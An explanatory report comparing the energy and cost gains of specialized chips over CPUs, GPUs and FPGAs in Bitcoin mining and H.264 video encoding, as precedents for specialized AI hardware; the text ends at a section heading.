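# Bitcoin mining and video encoding chips as precedents for the gains from specialized AI hardware

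## What does a chip built for one algorithm gain, and how is the gain measured?

An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is a chip built for one task or a narrow family of tasks. Most computing runs instead on processors that can execute any program but are slower and use more energy than an ASIC would for the same task. Bitcoin mining and video encoding are two unusually well-documented tasks for which engineers have built ASICs. A mining chip repeats one cryptographic calculation, and a video encoding chip compresses footage into a published format. In both tasks, the ASICs performed many times better than the more general processors used before them.

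People who forecast AI hardware cite Bitcoin mining and video encoding chips because they come closest to a measurement of what designers gain by giving up flexibility, and because spending on running AI is now high enough that a chip for one kind of model looks affordable. The chip start-up Etched argued in its 2024 announcement, *Etched is Making the Biggest Bet in AI*, that specialized chips (ASICs) had made graphics processors not worth running for Bitcoin mining, and predicted that the same would happen in AI.

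How much that argument is worth depends in part on what the large factors are factors of.

### From CPU to ASIC

The central processing unit (CPU) is the general-purpose processor in an ordinary computer. It runs a program, which is a list of simple instructions such as "add" or "jump". For each instruction, the CPU has to fetch it, decode it and bring the data to the right circuit. These steps let a CPU run any program, but they use a lot of energy. *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators* (Dally, Turakhia and Han, 2020) reports that fetching and interpreting an instruction takes 10 to 4,000 times the energy of a simple operation such as an addition.

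A graphics processing unit (GPU) still runs programs, but it gives up speed on any single chain of calculations to do thousands at once. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) compares an Intel server CPU with Nvidia's P100 GPU. The CPU does 28 calculations in parallel at about 3 billion clock cycles a second. The GPU does 3,584 in parallel at about a third of that clock speed, and moves nearly ten times as much data to and from memory. But it takes 80 cycles to get data from its nearest store, compared with 5 to 12 for the CPU. The GPU is therefore much faster for work that splits into many similar, predictable pieces, but slower for other work.

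The user of a field-programmable gate array (FPGA) configures its circuits after manufacture by setting a grid of small lookup tables and the switches between them. The switches take up space and use power. An ASIC's wiring is permanently set at the factory. An ASIC may also be fixed-function hardware, meaning that its circuits carry out one algorithm directly. Data passes through the algorithm's steps in order, and the chip has no instructions to fetch.

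ASICs differ in how much flexibility their designers gave up, and the difference matters for AI. Not every ASIC is fixed-function. For example, Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), an ASIC for neural networks, receives instructions from a host computer and can run many different networks.

The usual ordering, from flexible and wasteful to rigid and efficient, is CPU, GPU, FPGA, ASIC. It is only a rough guide. Dally and colleagues compared the work that each kind of chip does per joule of energy on two tasks. In genomics, where the task was to align gene sequences, the CPU filled 10.7 million table cells per joule, the GPU 256 million, the FPGA 977 million and the ASIC 16,279 million. In image recognition with a neural network, the CPU handled 9.9 images per joule, the FPGA 10.8, the GPU 70.6 and the ASIC 150. So the ASIC's lead over the GPU was about 64 times in one field and about 2 times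 in the other. The reason is that GPU makers have already built special circuits for neural networks into their chips. Even the factor of 2, by the paper's own account, comes from the type of memory attached to the two chips, since their arithmetic per watt is nearly identical. (Dally is chief scientist at Nvidia, the leading maker of GPUs, and has an interest in that conclusion.)

Flexible hardware also saves engineers time. The genomics program took one day to write for the GPU and two months to get working on the FPGA.

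Some calculations gain far more from specialized chips than others. Thompson and Spanuth list four properties that help: many parts of the calculation can run at once, its steps are stable and regular, it seldom needs data from distant memory, and it needs little numerical precision. Bitcoin mining has the first three to an extreme degree. Neural networks have all four to some degree, which is why GPUs suited them.

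### Four yardsticks

"Faster" and "more efficient" can each mean several things, and four measures recur in this field.

- **Speed per chip** is the number of tasks a chip completes per second. It says little by itself, because chips differ in size and power draw.
- **Speed per area** divides that number by the square millimetres of silicon, which largely determine what the chip costs to make.
- **Energy per unit of work** is the number of joules per task, or equivalently the watts a machine draws divided by its tasks per second.
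- **Work per dollar of total cost of ownership (TCO)** counts the purchase price plus the running costs, mainly electricity, cooling and the building, over the machine's service life.

The gain from one chip over another can differ widely depending on the measure. An early Bitcoin ASIC ran at about half the speed of a graphics card of the time but did about 40 times as much work per joule. *Measuring the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs* (Kuon and Rose, 2007) makes the comparison more carefully, using the same set of circuit designs implemented both ways with the same generation of transistors. For circuits made only of basic logic, the FPGA versions needed on average 35 times the silicon area, took three to four times as long per step and drew about 14 times the dynamic power, which is the power used to switch transistors. Multiplying the first two figures gives a gap in speed per area of 105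 to 140 times.

The spread is even wider when the gain is measured in money. In *Extreme Datacenter Specialization for Planet-Scale Computing*, Xie, Davidson and colleagues estimated costs for several tasks, including mining Litecoin, a cryptocurrency whose algorithm needs more on-chip memory than Bitcoin's. They compared a modelled ASIC server with a real graphics card (GPU) that has transistors of the same generation. The ratios in the table come from dividing their figures.

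| For each million hashes per second | CPU | GPU | ASIC | ASIC gain over CPU | ASIC gain over GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power (watts) | 2,000 | 452 | 2.92 | 685× | 155× |
| Purchase cost (dollars) | 6,360 | 635 | 10.8 | 589× | 59× |
| TCO (dollars) | 16,698 | 3,674 | 23.7 | 705× | 155× |

The ASIC's advantage over the GPU is much smaller in purchase cost than in power, probably because memory takes up silicon without drawing much electricity. The TCO line is based on three years of service for the GPU and one and a half for the ASIC. If each total covers only that chip's service life, the ASIC's advantage per year of service is closer to 78 times than 155.

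Estimates of this kind generally deserve some suspicion. Xie and colleagues also report a 199-fold TCO advantage for a neural-network ASIC over an Nvidia GPU. But they list the GPU's TCO at $8,499 per unit of speed and its purchase cost at $12,692, which cannot both be right because TCO includes the purchase cost.

Performance per dollar also depends on the seller's margin, which buyers pay on top of the cost of the silicon. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, finds that Nvidia's relatively high margins leave its GPUs with less performance per dollar than some custom ASICs. A company that designs its own chips can therefore get more performance per dollar even if those chips are no better engineered.

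A TCO ratio usually leaves out the non-recurring engineering cost (NRE), the one-time cost of designing a chip and preparing to manufacture it. Part of this cost is for masks, the stencils a factory uses to print each layer of the circuit. Xie and colleagues put the cost of a set of masks in early 2017 at $65,000 for very old manufacturing technology and $5.7 million for the most advanced they examined. Thompson and Spanuth put the total fixed cost of a specialized processor at about $80 million with leading-edge technology in 2018, and about $30 million with older technology.

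As a rule of thumb, Xie and colleagues suggest building a new chip when the computation already costs more per year than twice the chip's non-recurring engineering cost (NRE), and the chip would at least halve the total cost of ownership (TCO) per unit of work. For example, an operator who spends $20 million a year and pays $10 million for a design that halves the bill saves $10 million in the first year, which just covers the design. Because savings grow with the amount of computation, even a modest improvement is worth the design cost at a large enough scale, while a huge improvement may not be at a small scale.

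### How a headline ratio goes wrong

The most common problem is a weak baseline. CSET's *AI Chips*, a 2020 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that AI chips are tens or even thousands of times as fast and efficient as CPUs. The report counts GPUs as AI chips, so much of that range comes from the advantage of GPUs over CPUs. The range doesn't show how much an ASIC would gain over the GPUs that AI companies already use.

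Baselines can also be weak because nobody tuned them. In *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2010) re-examined published claims that GPUs ran highly parallel programs 10 to 1,000 times faster than CPUs. They optimized 14 such programs for both an Nvidia GPU and an Intel CPU, and found that the GPU was only 2.5 times faster on average. For one method of simulating fluids, they measured a 5-fold speedup, compared with the 114-fold speedup reported in an earlier paper. Sorting ran faster on the CPU. They attributed the earlier numbers partly to studies that compared powerful GPUs with laptop CPUs, and partly to studies that compared optimized GPU code with unoptimized CPU code.

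The team worked at Intel, which sells CPUs. In *Debunking Intel's Attempt to Debunk the GPU Performance Myth*, the blogger mrb objected that the team had compared a two-year-old GPU with a recent CPU. The objection is fair, though the team also favored the GPU by leaving out the time it takes to move data to it. A newer GPU would have raised the speedup above 2.5, but hardly to 114.

A chip's efficiency also depends on its process node, the manufacturing generation, which is named in nanometres (nm). Newer nodes have smaller numbers, fit more transistors into the same area and use less energy per operation. Across the eight nodes that Xie and colleagues examined, from 250 nm to 16 nm, energy per operation fell by a factor of 152. A 16 nm chip could therefore be that much more efficient than the same design at 250 nm without any specialization. For this reason, Adi Fuchs and David Wentzlaff,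 writing for SIGARCH, a professional society for computer architects, argue that any gain has to be split into the part that better transistors would have given anyway and the part that came from design.

Comparing chips made on different process nodes can also understate a gain. Dally and colleagues compared their 40 nm genomics accelerator with a 14 nm Intel CPU, which was three generations ahead. One pass through the innermost loop took 81 nanojoules on the CPU and 3.1 picojoules on the accelerator, a factor of 26,000, and the gap would have been larger if both chips had used the same transistors. However, the CPU figure seems to be for code without vector instructions, which process several numbers at once. That weaker baseline would overstate the gain, and the two errors don't necessarily cancel.

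Measuring the gain also requires accounting for the quality of the output. A fast video encoder that produces a bigger file for the same picture has not done the same job as a slower one. Similarly, an AI chip may save energy by calculating with fewer digits but give slightly worse answers. To account for this, Xie and colleagues compared the cost of training an image-recognition network to the same accuracy, 75.7%, on Google's second TPU and an Nvidia GPU, not just the number of images processed per dollar. The GPU version needed 84 passes through the training images and the TPU version 64, and the TPU's total cost was a little over half the GPU's. The difference in passes presumably comes more from the training software than from the chips, so even a fair comparison of results may not isolate the effect of the hardware.

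A hypothetical example shows how much such corrections can reduce a claimed gain. Suppose a company announces an ASIC that does "100 times more work per joule than conventional processors". The conventional processor is a CPU made on an older node, which completes 1 task per joule, while the ASIC, made on a newer node, completes 100. A GPU made on the same older node and running well-tuned code completes 10, so the ASIC is 10 times better than the GPU. If the newer node halves the energy of each operation, the same GPU made on that node would complete 20 tasks per joule. The announcement was accurate, but a buyer choosing between the ASIC and a current GPU should expect a gain of 5 times.

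### What can be frozen in AI

Nobody can rewire an ASIC, so its buyer is betting that the algorithm will outlast the chip. A frozen algorithm is one that will not change during the useful life of a chip built for it. The algorithm for a mining machine that is profitable for eighteen months therefore has to stay unchanged for much less time than the algorithm for a server chip used for five years.

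For a chip that computes Bitcoin's hash or handles a published video format, it is fairly clear what has to stay the same. But a neural network involves many design choices, some of which change far more often than others, and a chip designer can build them into hardware at three different levels.

The shallowest level of specialization is the arithmetic operation. Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication, a regular pattern of multiplying and adding. A chip can have a fixed circuit for that operation and leave everything else to software. In Google's first TPU, a matrix-multiplication unit fills about a quarter of the chip, and a program translates each new network into instructions for it. Researchers can change almost everything about their models, and the chip stays useful as long as the models still consist mostly of matrix multiplications.

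A designer can go further and fix the model architecture in the chip, meaning which operations the network performs, in what order and how they connect. Etched designed its Sohu chip for the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. According to TechRadar's *'Transformers would take over the world'*, Sohu cannot run the older convolutional and recurrent networks. It can still load a newly trained transformer. Etched justifies this bet by arguing that the architecture of leading models has changed only slightly since GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. But even a change that takes a programmer a few lines of code may require a circuit that the chip does not have.

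The deepest level of specialization builds a model's weights into the circuit. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and a large model has billions of them. Ordinarily, a chip stores them in memory and sends them to general-purpose multipliers. If the designer knows a weight in advance, a simpler circuit can replace the multiplier. Multiplying a binary number by 8, for example, just shifts its digits three places, which requires only wires. Dally and colleagues mention this technique as an advantage of FPGAs, whose owners can reconfigure the circuits when the weights change. An ASIC built this way can run only one trained model, so even a retrained version with the same architecture needs a new chip.

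## How far did Bitcoin chips overtake GPUs?

The calculation used in Bitcoin mining has stayed the same since the system started in January 2009, and its core fits in a few lines of code. If a fixed-function chip can beat a GPU by a huge factor on any task, it should do so on this one.

### What a mining machine computes

Bitcoin is a ledger of payments that thousands of computers keep without a central record keeper. New payments enter the ledger in batches called blocks, roughly one every ten minutes. Mining is the contest to add the next block. The winner collects newly issued bitcoins (50 per block in 2009, 12.5 by 2017) plus the fees payers attach.

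The contest uses a hash function called SHA-256. A hash function turns data of any length into a number of fixed length, in this case 256 binary digits (bits). Changing one bit of the input gives an unrelated output, and nobody knows a practical way to get an output of a particular kind except by trying one input after another. A miner, which is the trade's word for both the machine and its owner, does this:

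1. Assemble a block header of 80 bytes. It holds a version number, the hash of the previous block, a hash that summarizes the new payments, the time, the current difficulty and the nonce, a meaningless 32-bit number that the miner may set to anything.
2. Apply SHA-256 to the header, then apply SHA-256 again to the result.
3. Compare the final number with a target. If it is lower, publish the block and collect the reward. If not, add one to the nonce and go back to step 2.

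A Bitcoin miner succeeds when it finds a hash below a target, which Taylor (2017), in *The Evolution of Bitcoin Hardware*, gives as 65,535 × 2²⁰⁸ divided by the difficulty. At a difficulty of 1, about one hash in 4.3 billion is low enough. The earliest network made about 7 million attempts a second, enough for one success every ten minutes. Bitcoin's software recalculates the difficulty every 2,016 blocks to keep that pace. If the total speed of the world's miners doubles, the difficulty doubles, and each existing machine's share of the reward halves. By July 2017 the difficulty had reached 850 billion.

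SHA-256 processes data in 512-bit chunks. For each chunk, it mixes a running state of eight 32-bit numbers in 64 rounds. Each round adds, rotates and combines these numbers bit by bit, using a different constant. The header is 640 bits, so it needs two chunks, and the nonce is in the second. The first chunk therefore gives the same result for every nonce, so mining software computes that result (the "midstate") once and reuses it. Each trial then takes two passes of 64 rounds, one to finish the header and one for the second SHA-256. Taylor puts the total at a few thousand simple operations.

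Each round needs the output of the round before, so extra hardware can't do much to finish a single hash sooner. But each nonce is a separate guess, so a machine can try as many at once as it has circuits for.

A trial also involves very little data. The running state and the chunk together take up 96 bytes, which fit in the circuit itself, so the chip needs no external memory. It receives a header and sends something back only when it finds a low enough number, which is rare. At 580 trillion hashes a second, one of the fastest current machines would try all 4.3 billion nonces for a header in about 7 microseconds and then need a slightly different header, but each new header requires only a few dozen bytes of input for billions of hashes.

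Miners can also accept error rates that would be unacceptable in most other uses of a processor. *Bitcoin Mining*, a set of lecture slides from the University of New Mexico, points out that overclocking a GPU by 50% can be worthwhile even if 30% of its hashes come out wrong, because it still produces slightly more correct hashes than before (1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05). A wrong hash wastes a trial and very occasionally loses a block.

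Finally, the rule is very hard to change. The security researcher Dan Kaminsky proposed a different function at a Bitcoin conference in May 2013, but Bitcoin still uses double SHA-256. A switch would require the people who run Bitcoin's software to adopt the new rule together, and it would make the existing mining chips worthless. (Some smaller coins have switched, partly to shut ASICs out.)

### One hash per clock cycle

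A CPU or GPU computes the 64 rounds by repeatedly sending instructions to the same few arithmetic circuits. Designers of FPGA miners instead "unrolled" the loop by building a separate circuit for each round, with registers between the circuits to store the intermediate numbers. On every clock tick, each trial moves one stage along, a new nonce enters and a finished hash comes out. The pipeline therefore completes one hash per tick, even though each nonce takes many ticks to get through.

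Published speeds match this description. A board with four Xilinx Spartan-6 FPGAs reached 860 million hashes per second at a clock speed of 216 MHz. That is 215 million hashes per second per chip, or almost exactly one per clock tick. The same arithmetic works for a much larger design, the best 28 nm mining chip in *Moonwalk* (Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues, 2017). It has 769 pipelines and runs at 149 MHz, so it should produce about 115 billion hashes per second. For a server with 72 chips, this gives a total within 1% of the reported speed.

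Layouts other than an unrolled pipeline can also work well. BitFury, later one of the companies that dominated the business, used "rolled" circuits that keep the data in place and repeat the rounds there. Its 55 nm chip of mid-2013 used less energy per hash than several 28 nm chips released a few months later.

### From CPUs to ASICs

*Bitcoin and The Age of Bespoke Silicon* (Taylor, 2013) describes how hobbyists organized and paid for the first mining chips themselves, and in about four years had machines orders of magnitude better than anything they could buy from Intel, Nvidia or AMD.

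Bitcoin miners started with ordinary CPUs. An overclocked six-core Intel Core i7 eventually reached 33 million hashes per second (MH/s) using vector instructions. Mining software for GPUs appeared in September and October 2010. Nvidia's GTX 570 reached 155 MH/s, and AMD's Radeon HD 7970, a $450 card built on the 28 nm process, later reached 675 MH/s. Owners suspended five cards above a cheap motherboard in the open air, and one owner filled a rack with 69 GPUs and cooled it with a dozen box fans.

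The first open-source FPGA miner came out in June 2011, and the first ASICs followed in January 2013. Three companies competed to make them. Butterfly Labs took orders first, in June 2012, but its chip drew four to eight times as much power as planned, and the company needed nearly a year to clear its backlog. ASICMiner raised about $160,000 from an online share sale and had its boards by the end of January. Avalon delivered the first complete machine to a customer on January 30, and the machine earned about 15 bitcoins on its first day.

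The usual measure of a miner's efficiency is joules per terahash (J/TH), the energy it uses to compute a trillion hashes, so lower is better. Older sources use watts per GH/s (a billion hashes per second) or the equivalent joules per gigahash. One joule per gigahash equals 1,000 J/TH, so mixing up the units causes a thousandfold error, which can look plausible in this field.

The table gives the energy use of every generation in J/TH. The last column divides the HD 7970's energy per hash by that of each machine, assuming the card draws 200 watts, the figure Taylor gives for AMD GPUs. The CPU and GPU dates are when miners began using that kind of processor, and the models measured are somewhat later.

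| Date | Hardware | J/TH | Gain over the HD 7970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | CPU: two Intel Core i7-3930K | 2,385,000 | 0.12× |
| 2010 | GPU: AMD Radeon HD 7970, 28 nm | 296,000 | 1× |
| June 2011 | FPGA: board with four Spartan-6 chips | 45,300 | 6.5× |
| Early 2013 | ASIC: ASICMiner Block Erupter, 130 nm | 7,580 | 39× |
| Mid-2013 | ASIC: BitFury, 55 nm | 800 | 370× |
| December 2014 | ASIC: Bitmain Antminer S5, 28 nm | 511 | 580× |
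| September 2015 | ASIC: Bitmain Antminer S7, 28 nm | 277 | 1,070× |
| Mid-2016 | ASIC: Bitmain Antminer S9, 16 nm | 98 | 3,020× |
| January 2026 | ASIC: Bitmain Antminer S23 Hydro | 9.5 | 31,200× |
| April 2026 | ASIC: Bitdeer SEALMINER A4 Ultra Hydro | 9.45 | 31,400× |

The CPU row comes from Xie and colleagues, the S5 and S7 rows from the hobby site MiningBoard, and the figures for 2010 to 2013 and the S9 from Taylor. The S9 is a shoebox-sized machine with 189 chips that does 13.5 trillion hashes per second (13.5 TH/s) on 1,323 watts. Each chip does about 71 billion hashes per second on 7 watts, roughly 106 times the speed of the GPU.

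The figures for the newest machines come from their makers. Bitmain's *Antminer S23 Hyd. Product Manual* (2025) lists 580 TH/s at 5,510 watts, measured at the wall socket. Bitmain presented the machine in May 2025, according to TheEnergyMag's *Bitmain Unveils S23 Bitcoin Miner Touting 9.5 J/TH Efficiency* (2025), while ASIC Miner Value's *Antminer S23 Hyd (580Th/s)* gives its release date as January 2026. Bitdeer (2026) lists the A4 Ultra Hydro at 886 TH/s and 8,373 watts and warns that the efficiency of delivered machines may differ by 5% either way. The difference in efficiency between the two machines is well inside that tolerance, so neither is clearly ahead. Delivered machines may fall short of their specifications, as those from Butterfly Labs did, but even a 20% error would hardly affect the comparison with GPUs.

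The GPU's power draw is a bigger source of uncertainty. Xie and colleagues report 285 watts for the same card, rather than 200, which raises its energy use to 419,000 J/TH and the A4's advantage from about 31,000 times to about 44,000 times. The FPGA figure is also uncertain, because Taylor gives 39 watts for the four-chip board in one place and 60 watts for boards of that kind in another.

Published ratios can be even less precise. Taylor says BitFury's 16 nm miners, which use about 70 J/TH, are 8,000 times as energy-efficient as GPU miners. Compared with the HD 7970, they are about 4,200 times as efficient if the card draws 200 watts, or 6,000 times if it draws 285. The 8,000 figure may refer to an older card.

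The GPU's speed, at least, is a strong baseline, unlike the weak ones that inflated the old comparisons of GPUs with CPUs. The people who tuned the mining code earned money from every extra hash. The card has 2,048 arithmetic units running at a little over 0.9 GHz, enough for about 2,800 operations per hash. A double hash takes a few thousand operations, so the software can't have left much of the hardware idle.

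### Why FPGAs lasted only nineteen months

FPGA miners used several times less energy than GPUs but never displaced them, partly because they cost more to buy. The four-chip board cost $1,060, or about $1,230 per GH/s, compared with about $670 for the HD 7970. GPU makers sold in huge volumes and used newer process nodes.

The FPGA's owner had to earn back the difference through lower electricity bills. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the GPU uses $1.42 of electricity a day for each GH/s and the FPGA board about 22 cents. Saving $1.20 a day, the owner would take over 15 months to recover the extra $560 or so, which agrees with Taylor's estimate of a year or two. Butterfly Labs sold a similar board for $599, close to the GPU's price per hash, so its buyers would have broken even much sooner.

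Butterfly Labs advertised its ASICs in June 2012 at $1,299 for 60 GH/s, or $22 per GH/s, about a thirtieth of the GPU's price per GH/s. Those machines were late, but Avalon delivered on time. According to Gizmodo, the Avalon ASIC that came out in February 2013 had sixty times the hashing power of an FPGA rig that had gone on sale a month earlier for $2,000, and it cost less.

ASICs also hurt miners who didn't buy them, because each new ASIC pushed up the mining difficulty and reduced what every existing machine earned. With electricity at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, running a GPU lost money once daily income per GH/s fell below $1.42. The threshold was 22 cents for an FPGA and 4 cents for ASICMiner's first chip. Because a mining machine earns most of its lifetime income in its first months, owners of older hardware had little to gain by waiting for a recovery.

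Miners gained almost nothing from being able to rewire an FPGA, because the mining algorithm never changed. But FPGAs were a cheap way to develop and test a circuit, which helped designers create the ASICs that replaced them. The first ASICs were loosely copied from FPGA designs, and N.G. Zhang, one of Avalon's founders, had made his name with an FPGA mining board.

### The same comparison at 28 nanometres

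The 31,000-fold lead comes from comparing a 28 nm graphics card with machines that have far newer transistors. Comparing chips on the same process node is easy, because several companies also sold 28 nm mining ASICs. Bitmain introduced a 28 nm chip just before each of the Antminer S5 and S7, according to Bitcoin Wiki's *List of Bitcoin mining ASICs*. Xie and colleagues also modelled a complete 28 nm mining server.

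| 28 nm miner | J/TH | Gain over the HD 7970 at 200 W | Gain over the HD 7970 at 285 W |
|---|---|---|---|
| HashFast and CoinTerra, from late 2013 | over 1,100 | under 270× | under 380× |
| Butterfly Labs, Spondoolies and Bitmain, early 28 nm models | about 700 | 420× | 600× |
| Server modelled by Xie and colleagues | 508 | 580× | 820× |
| Antminer S5, December 2014 | 511 | 580× | 820× |
| Antminer S7, September 2015 | 277 | 1,070× | 1,510× |

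With equal transistors, ASICs were at first a few hundred times as energy-efficient as GPUs, and 1,000 to 1,500 times as efficient after two years of refinement. The remaining 29-fold gain, from the S7 to the A4, came from both newer process nodes and later design work.

Part of the same-node gain comes from running the chip at low voltage. The 28 nm chip in Khazraee and colleagues' model runs at 0.46 volts, about half the normal 0.9. Switching energy scales roughly with the square of the voltage, so the lower voltage cuts it to about a quarter. It also slows the clock, but a mining company can compensate with more circuits because the trials are independent. By this rough estimate, the same design at normal voltage would be about 170 to 240 times as energy-efficient as the GPU.

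Khazraee and colleagues also compared a 28 nm GPU with ASICs that had much worse transistors. They modelled mining chips at eight nodes back to 250 nm, a 1990s technology on which each operation takes about 69 times as much energy as at 28 nm. Even the 250 nm ASIC used a sixteenth as much energy per hash as the GPU (assuming the GPU draws 285 watts), and its hardware cost an eighth as much. They estimated the one-time cost of designing it at $561,000, compared with $2.8 million for a 28 nm chip. This explains how ASICMiner, with its 130 nm chip and very little money, could put GPU miners out of business.

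The model seems about right, though if anything it slightly overestimates the energy use of later chips. It predicts 4,350 J/TH at 130 nm, where ASICMiner's hurried first product used 7,580. At 16 nm it predicts 221 J/TH, and the Antminer S9 used 98.

The same-node cost gap is similar in size but less certain. Xie and colleagues put the hardware cost at $588 per GH/s for the GPU and $1.08 for the modelled ASIC server, a factor of about 540. They get a factor of 1,057 for total cost of ownership, but the ASIC's shorter service life may roughly halve that, as with Litecoin. Khazraee and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Xie's, get 800 for nearly the same pair of machines.

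Early customers got much less of this gain because the sellers kept a good part of it. ASICMiner's chip was 39 times as energy-efficient as the GPU but only 4.4 times cheaper per GH/s. Avalon charged $1,299 for its first machines and 75 bitcoins, worth $5,500 by late March 2013, for later ones. At $5,500 a machine, a GH/s cost $83, about an eighth of what it cost on a GPU.

### A 2026 miner against a current GPU

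The A4's lead over a current GPU is smaller than its 31,000-fold lead over a 2012 graphics card, because GPUs have also moved to newer nodes. If GPUs had improved at this task as fast as mining ASICs have since the S7, the lead would still be about 1,070 times. If they had not improved at all, it would be 31,000 times. The true figure should lie between the two.

The 16 nm Antminer S9 helps narrow the range. Khazraee and colleagues estimate that moving from 28 nm to 16 nm cuts the energy per operation by a factor of 2.2. An HD 7970 remade at 16 nm would use about 134,000 J/TH, or 190,000 on the higher estimate of its power draw, so the S9 would be 1,400 to 1,900 times as energy-efficient. The further gain from later nodes is a guess, but if a 2026 GPU uses a fifth to a tenth as much energy per hash as the HD 7970, the A4 is roughly 3,000 to 6,000 times as efficient as that GPU.

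## Why does a fixed-function chip use so much less energy?

Low voltage explains only a factor of about four in the mining ASIC's energy advantage over a graphics card made on the same node. The rest must come from the other things a programmable processor does while it calculates.

The mining figures are totals, so they don't show where the energy goes. The best source for that is a Stanford University study of video encoding, *Understanding Sources of Inefficiency in General-Purpose Chips* (2011). Hameed, Qadeer and colleagues turned a general-purpose processor into a specialized encoder one step at a time and worked out the energy use at each step.

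### The five stages of encoding

A video is a series of still pictures, or frames, and most of each frame looks much like the one before. An encoder for H.264, a widely used video format, therefore describes a frame mainly as pieces of an earlier frame that have moved. It divides the frame into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels (3,600 blocks at 720p, which is 1,280 by 720 pixels) and takes each block through five stages:

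1. **Integer motion estimation** slides the block across part of an earlier frame, one whole pixel at a time, to find the best match.
2. **Fractional motion estimation** refines the match to a quarter of a pixel. The encoder has to calculate the in-between pixels by blending their neighbors.
3. **Intra prediction** makes an alternative guess at the block from parts of the same frame that are already encoded.
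4. **Transform and quantization** takes the difference between the block and its prediction, converts it into a set of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds their strengths to save space.
5. **Entropy coding** packs the results into as few bits as possible by spending fewer bits on likelier values.

To score a possible match, the encoder subtracts each pixel from its counterpart, drops any minus sign and adds up the 256 results. It then chooses the position with the lowest sum. Each subtraction involves only 8-bit numbers, but the encoder has to score every block at many positions. In the Stanford team's software, the two motion stages used 92% of the energy. Intra prediction, transform and quantization together used 6%, and entropy coding used 1.7%.

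### From four processors to an encoder

The team started with four small processors from Tensilica, whose customers can add their own instructions to its designs. One processor handled integer motion estimation, one fractional motion estimation, one prediction and transform, and one entropy coding, so four blocks were in progress at once. More processors would have made the encoder faster without changing the energy per frame.

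The Stanford team compared these processors with an ASIC from National Taiwan University. *Analysis and Architecture Design of an HDTV720p 30 Frames/s H.264/AVC Encoder* (Chen, Chien and colleagues, 2006) describes the chip as a prototype. Made on a 180 nm process, it used 785 milliwatts to encode 30 frames of 720p video a second, or about 26 millijoules per frame. The team scaled that to 4 millijoules per frame to estimate what the same design would use at 90 nm, the node of their own processors.

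| Version | Operations per instruction | Energy per frame, relative to the ASIC |
|---|---|---|
| Four unmodified processors | 1 | 500× |
| With wide parallel instructions | 8 to 18 | about 50× |
| With units built for each algorithm | up to 256 | about 3× |
| ASIC | no instructions | 1× |

The final version was as fast as the ASIC and took up a similar area of silicon. It used 160 to 170 times less energy than the unmodified processors.

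These figures are approximate. In the 2010 conference version of the study, Hameed and colleagues attributed a 7-fold energy saving to the wide instructions and a further 25-fold saving to the specialized units, for about the same total. The processor energies are also estimates from simulation. *Convolution Engine* (2015), a follow-up from the same team, puts the error in its own estimates at up to 30%, and the earlier estimates are presumably no more accurate.

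### Where 140 picojoules go

The unmodified processors executed about 8.6 billion instructions to encode one frame, using roughly 140 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule) per instruction. *Convolution Engine* reports that the useful part of an instruction, such as subtracting one pixel from another, takes only 0.2 to 0.5 pJ at 90 nm. By that measure, each instruction uses 280 to 700 times as much energy as the arithmetic it performs.

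An ASIC saves some energy by not fetching or decoding instructions. Hameed and colleagues found that eliminating these steps would raise a processor's efficiency by less than a third, which means saving less than a quarter of the energy, or under 35 pJ per instruction. Most of the processor's remaining energy goes on moving and holding data. The processor reads numbers from a cache, a small memory on the chip, using about 25 pJ per read. It then copies them into registers, the few storage slots that its arithmetic circuits can reach directly. More registers hold intermediate results between the steps of each instruction, and a clock signal synchronizes all the registers.

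Removing everything except the arithmetic units would cut the processor's energy use only 20-fold, so it would still use about 25 times as much energy as the ASIC. In slides on the study, Hameed and colleagues explain that the arithmetic unit uses around 5 pJ, at least ten times what the bare operation needs. A general-purpose unit has to handle wide numbers and many kinds of operation, while an ASIC designer can build a unit that only subtracts 8-bit pixels.

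Removing the overhead around the arithmetic cuts energy use by a factor of about 20, and trimming the arithmetic to fit the job cuts it by another factor of 10 to 25. Together, these savings let the ASIC use 200 to 500 times less energy.

### Why wide instructions were not enough

Chip designers usually reduce overhead by making each instruction do more, as with the vector instructions in ordinary CPUs. The Stanford team added vector instructions that worked on 8 to 18 numbers at once, let each processor start two or three operations per clock cycle, and merged common sequences of instructions into single ones.

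These changes made the two motion stages 15 and 30 times faster and cut the encoder's total energy use about tenfold. Around 90% of the remaining energy was still overhead. One reason is that the narrower arithmetic units used about a quarter as much energy per operation, so even a much smaller overhead was still far larger than the energy used for arithmetic.

Even wider instructions would not have helped much, because ordinary registers can't supply the arithmetic units with enough pixels at once. A typical vector register holds 16 pixels, one row of a block. To compare more, the processor would have to read several rows together, which ordinary registers don't allow. To try the next position to the right, it also has to shift every row by a pixel, which takes extra instructions. In an example from *Convolution Engine* with blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, a vector processor fetches each pixel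 from memory eight times.

Doing many things at once doesn't by itself save energy. In a simulation reported in *Convolution Engine*, a GPU ran the block-matching step 40 times faster than a small vector processor but used 30 times as much energy, largely because of the energy needed to get data to its many arithmetic units.

The Stanford team solved this by designing storage for the specific computation. For integer motion estimation, they built a register that holds a 16-by-16 patch of the earlier frame and can shift it one pixel up, down, left or right in a single cycle. Wires connect each pixel directly to one of 256 small circuits that compute differences, and the results go straight into an adder. One instruction can therefore score a complete position, and moving to the next position requires very little new data. Hameed and colleagues called these "magic" instructions because a programmer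 could hardly derive them from the code alone.

Fractional motion estimation got similar treatment. To create a pixel halfway between two others, H.264 takes a weighted sum of six neighbors in a row:

−2 to +3 positions: x₋₂ − 5x₋₁ + 20x₀ + 20x₁ − 5x₂ + x₃ (then scaled back to the normal pixel range)

Each sum uses six neighboring pixels in a row, and the next sum reuses five of them. An ordinary processor moves those five again. The team instead built a six-slot register that shifts its pixels over by one place when a new one enters. All six slots connect to a circuit that computes the whole sum. The storage and arithmetic for this step used less than a thirtieth of the energy of the conventional approach.

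With these units in place, 35% to 40% of the energy in the two motion stages went into arithmetic. The processors still ran programs, so a programmer could change how the encoder used the new instructions. But each stage needed two or three special units, and the team conceded that some might call the result an ASIC inside a processor.

### The stage that resists parallel hardware

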